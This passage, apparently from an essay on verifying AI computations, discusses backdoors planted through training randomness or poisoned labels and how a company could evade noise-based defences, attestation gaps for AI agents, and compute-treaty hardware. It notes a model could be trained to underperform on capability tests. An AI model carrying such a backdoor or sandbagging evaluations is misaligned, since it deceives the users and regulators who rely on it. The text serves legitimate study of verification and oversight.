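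Kudelski Security recommends proving that the training followed its specification, so that hidden weaknesses don't go unnoticed until somebody exploits them. Goldwasser and colleagues found that this helps only in part. Training uses random numbers, and a dishonest choice of those numbers can plant the hidden behaviour even if the data and the training program are as agreed. The proof would also have to show where the random numbers came from. A bigger difficulty is that the proof helps only if the bank specifies the training itself and uses the training company just for its computers. If the bank hires the company for its expertise, the company designs the training, and a proof would show only that it had followed its own design.

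The bank could also try to disable the secret without finding it, by adding small random changes to each application before the model processes it. A precisely chosen alteration might then no longer work. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this requires knowing roughly how large the secret alterations are. A company that expected this defence could design the secret to use larger alterations.

Later research has narrowed the problem. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels in its training data, which are the answers the model is supposed to learn. If training can teach the model a secret rule from labelled examples, an investigator with access to the model and as many labelled examples of the rule as the attacker used can learn it through the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a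 rule that is too hard for the investigator to learn this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no hidden rule was both effective and impossible to recover.

This is reassuring for a bank that worries about someone tampering with its records of past loans, although finding enough examples of the secret rule may be difficult. It helps less against a company that trains the whole model, because that company can manipulate more than the labels. Kaneko points out that the 2022 result, like related results by other researchers in 2024 and 2025, relies on ways of influencing the model other than through labels.

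### Integrity and coverage

In *Reconstructive Authority Model* (April 2026), the independent researcher Fernandez described a more general version of the gap, writing that "integrity does not imply semantic correctness." The paper is about AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, and the attestations that are supposed to keep them in check. In one example, the system authorises an agent to transfer 10,000 dollars because a customer's risk looks low. Before the money leaves, a regulator issues an alert that might forbid the transfer. The alert isn't among the facts that the system attests, so every check passes and the agent sends the money.

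Fernandez separates integrity from coverage, which means that the observed facts were enough to justify the action. If the system can't prove some of the facts that matter, one of those facts may make the action wrong, and a decision based only on provable facts can't take it into account.

The argument is sound, but it is close to true by definition. The theorem assumes that the provable facts always omit something relevant, and its proof uses a case in which the omission is decisive. That assumption is reasonable for a money transfer and for the refused applicant, where the proof covers the entry for a missed payment but not whose payment it was. It fails for some other questions, such as whether the order of winners in a lottery follows from the committed applications and random numbers, because the proof covers everything the answer depends on.

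Fernandez also ran a simulation, which adds little support. It compared attestation with a proposed system that acts only if it can establish every necessary condition. When attestation could prove a tenth of the relevant facts, 42.3 percent of the actions it allowed were invalid, while the proposed system allowed no invalid ones. But the simulated attestation treated unknown facts as harmless, so 23.3 percent of the actions it allowed were invalid even when it could prove everything. The proposed system checked exactly the conditions that made an action valid in the simulation, so its perfect result was guaranteed by its design. It also never blocked a valid action, which would be very hard in practice for a system that stops whenever information is missing. Fernandez acknowledges that the simulation is idealised and that nobody has yet tested the proposal on real systems.

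### Padlocks, labels and trust

People might misread a valid proof the way they misread the padlock that web browsers displayed for years when the connection to a website was encrypted. The padlock meant that outsiders couldn't easily read what the user sent, but the website could still belong to a criminal. Vumetric's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites* (2023) quotes the developers of Google's browser, who found in 2021 that only 11 percent of study participants understood precisely what the padlock meant. Nearly all phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords, had it too. Google therefore decided to remove the icon. The 11 percent figure doesn't measure how much more people trusted a site because of the padlock.

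Experiments with labels on AI products have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased users' trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) found that labeling AI in cars "trustworthy" had no statistically significant effect on whether people thought such systems abuse the information they have about their users.

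*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) is the closest to the subject of proofs. Robo-advisors are programs that give investment advice. Formal verification checks mathematically that software meets its specification. The full title asks whether such verification is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". If so, asking people how much they trust a certificate would be a poor way to measure its influence on their behavior.

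The earlier findings the paper reviews are also mixed. Seals on online shops increased trust, and a 2020 study suggested that labels raise trust in a system only up to a point. In surveys, about 71 percent of investors who had used robo-advisors called certification very important when choosing a financial adviser, but people can value a certificate without knowing what it covers.

No published experiment appears to have tested how people react to a cryptographic proof of an AI decision. Researchers could give two groups the same refusal letter, one with a note that the proof is valid, and ask whether the missed payment cited in the letter really belongs to the applicant and whether the rule is fair. The proof establishes neither, so if the note increased confidence on either point, it would have raised trust too far. The evidence from padlocks makes this danger plausible. A lender could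 easily reduce the risk by writing "our published scorecard computed this score from the file below" instead of "verified decision".

### The model the customer paid for

Some customers only want to know which computation ran. Kudelski Security describes a client, Bob, who pays for answers from GPT-4 and wants to be sure they don't come from the older GPT-3. Bob may have tried both and decided that GPT-4 is good enough. He doesn't need to know why it gives a particular answer, so a proof that the promised model ran is enough for him.

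Tests of companies offering Kimi K2 showed that his worry is realistic. South and colleagues point out that better models may cost more to run, which gives providers a reason to substitute cheaper ones.

The limited guarantee that Anchuri and colleagues offer may be enough for Bob, since his main concern would be a substantially different model. They also describe an alternative in which two servers run the same request, which protects the customer as long as at least one server is honest.

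If Bob then uses GPT-4 to assess loan applications, the people he turns down will want to know why. They didn't choose the model, and evidence that Bob got what he paid for doesn't explain his decision.

### Agreements about computing power

States that agreed to limit the training of powerful AI models would also need to know what had run on each other's computers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware for this, called flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that observes what goes in and out and signs statements about it. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key. The design would be public so that rival states could examine it.

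The simplest use is to count arithmetic operations. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ of them. If 2,000 chips each averaged 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would reach that number in about 116 days. Regulators currently depend on what developers report. Ansari found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to check those figures. With flexHEGs, the chips could combine their counts and sign a statement that the total stayed below an agreed limit. Other states could check the statement without learning the exact total or anything else about the model.

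The proposal also includes claims that depend on how a model behaves or how people use it. The table separates these claims from what the hardware could establish if it worked as intended.

| Subject of the claim | What the hardware could establish | What would remain open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Location | Roughly where the chips are | Who uses them and for what |
| Training compute | The training stayed below a limit | Whether a model below the limit is safe |
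| Training method | The developer used an agreed method | Whether that method makes the model safer |
| Deployment | The model runs only on approved chips, with agreed safeguards | Whether the safeguards work |
| Capability or safety test | The model got a certain score | Whether the score reflects what the model can do |
| Misuse | Which computation ran | What somebody did with the result |

None of this hardware is ready for a treaty. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most, including counters built into chips and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least mature. NVIDIA's H100 chips already count operations, but the company designed those counters for finding faults, so a determined state could probably interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely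 enough. Even then, the counts would cover only chips with the hardware. Petrie and colleagues expect some computing power will always escape such a system, so they think it can govern only the largest AI projects.

Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge a problem with claims that depend on behaviour. A state could train a model to do badly on a capability test, and the hardware would then sign a low score that was weak evidence of what the model could do. They call preventing this "a very difficult open problem". The chips might be able to show that no such training had taken place, but doing so without revealing private details would be hard. Listing every dangerous capability in advance would also be hard.

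Misuse depends on people's intentions. If a state uses a model to search a computer system for security flaws, the computation may be the same whether the state means to repair the flaws or exploit them. To tell the difference, Petrie and colleagues would rely on other sources, such as inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence services.
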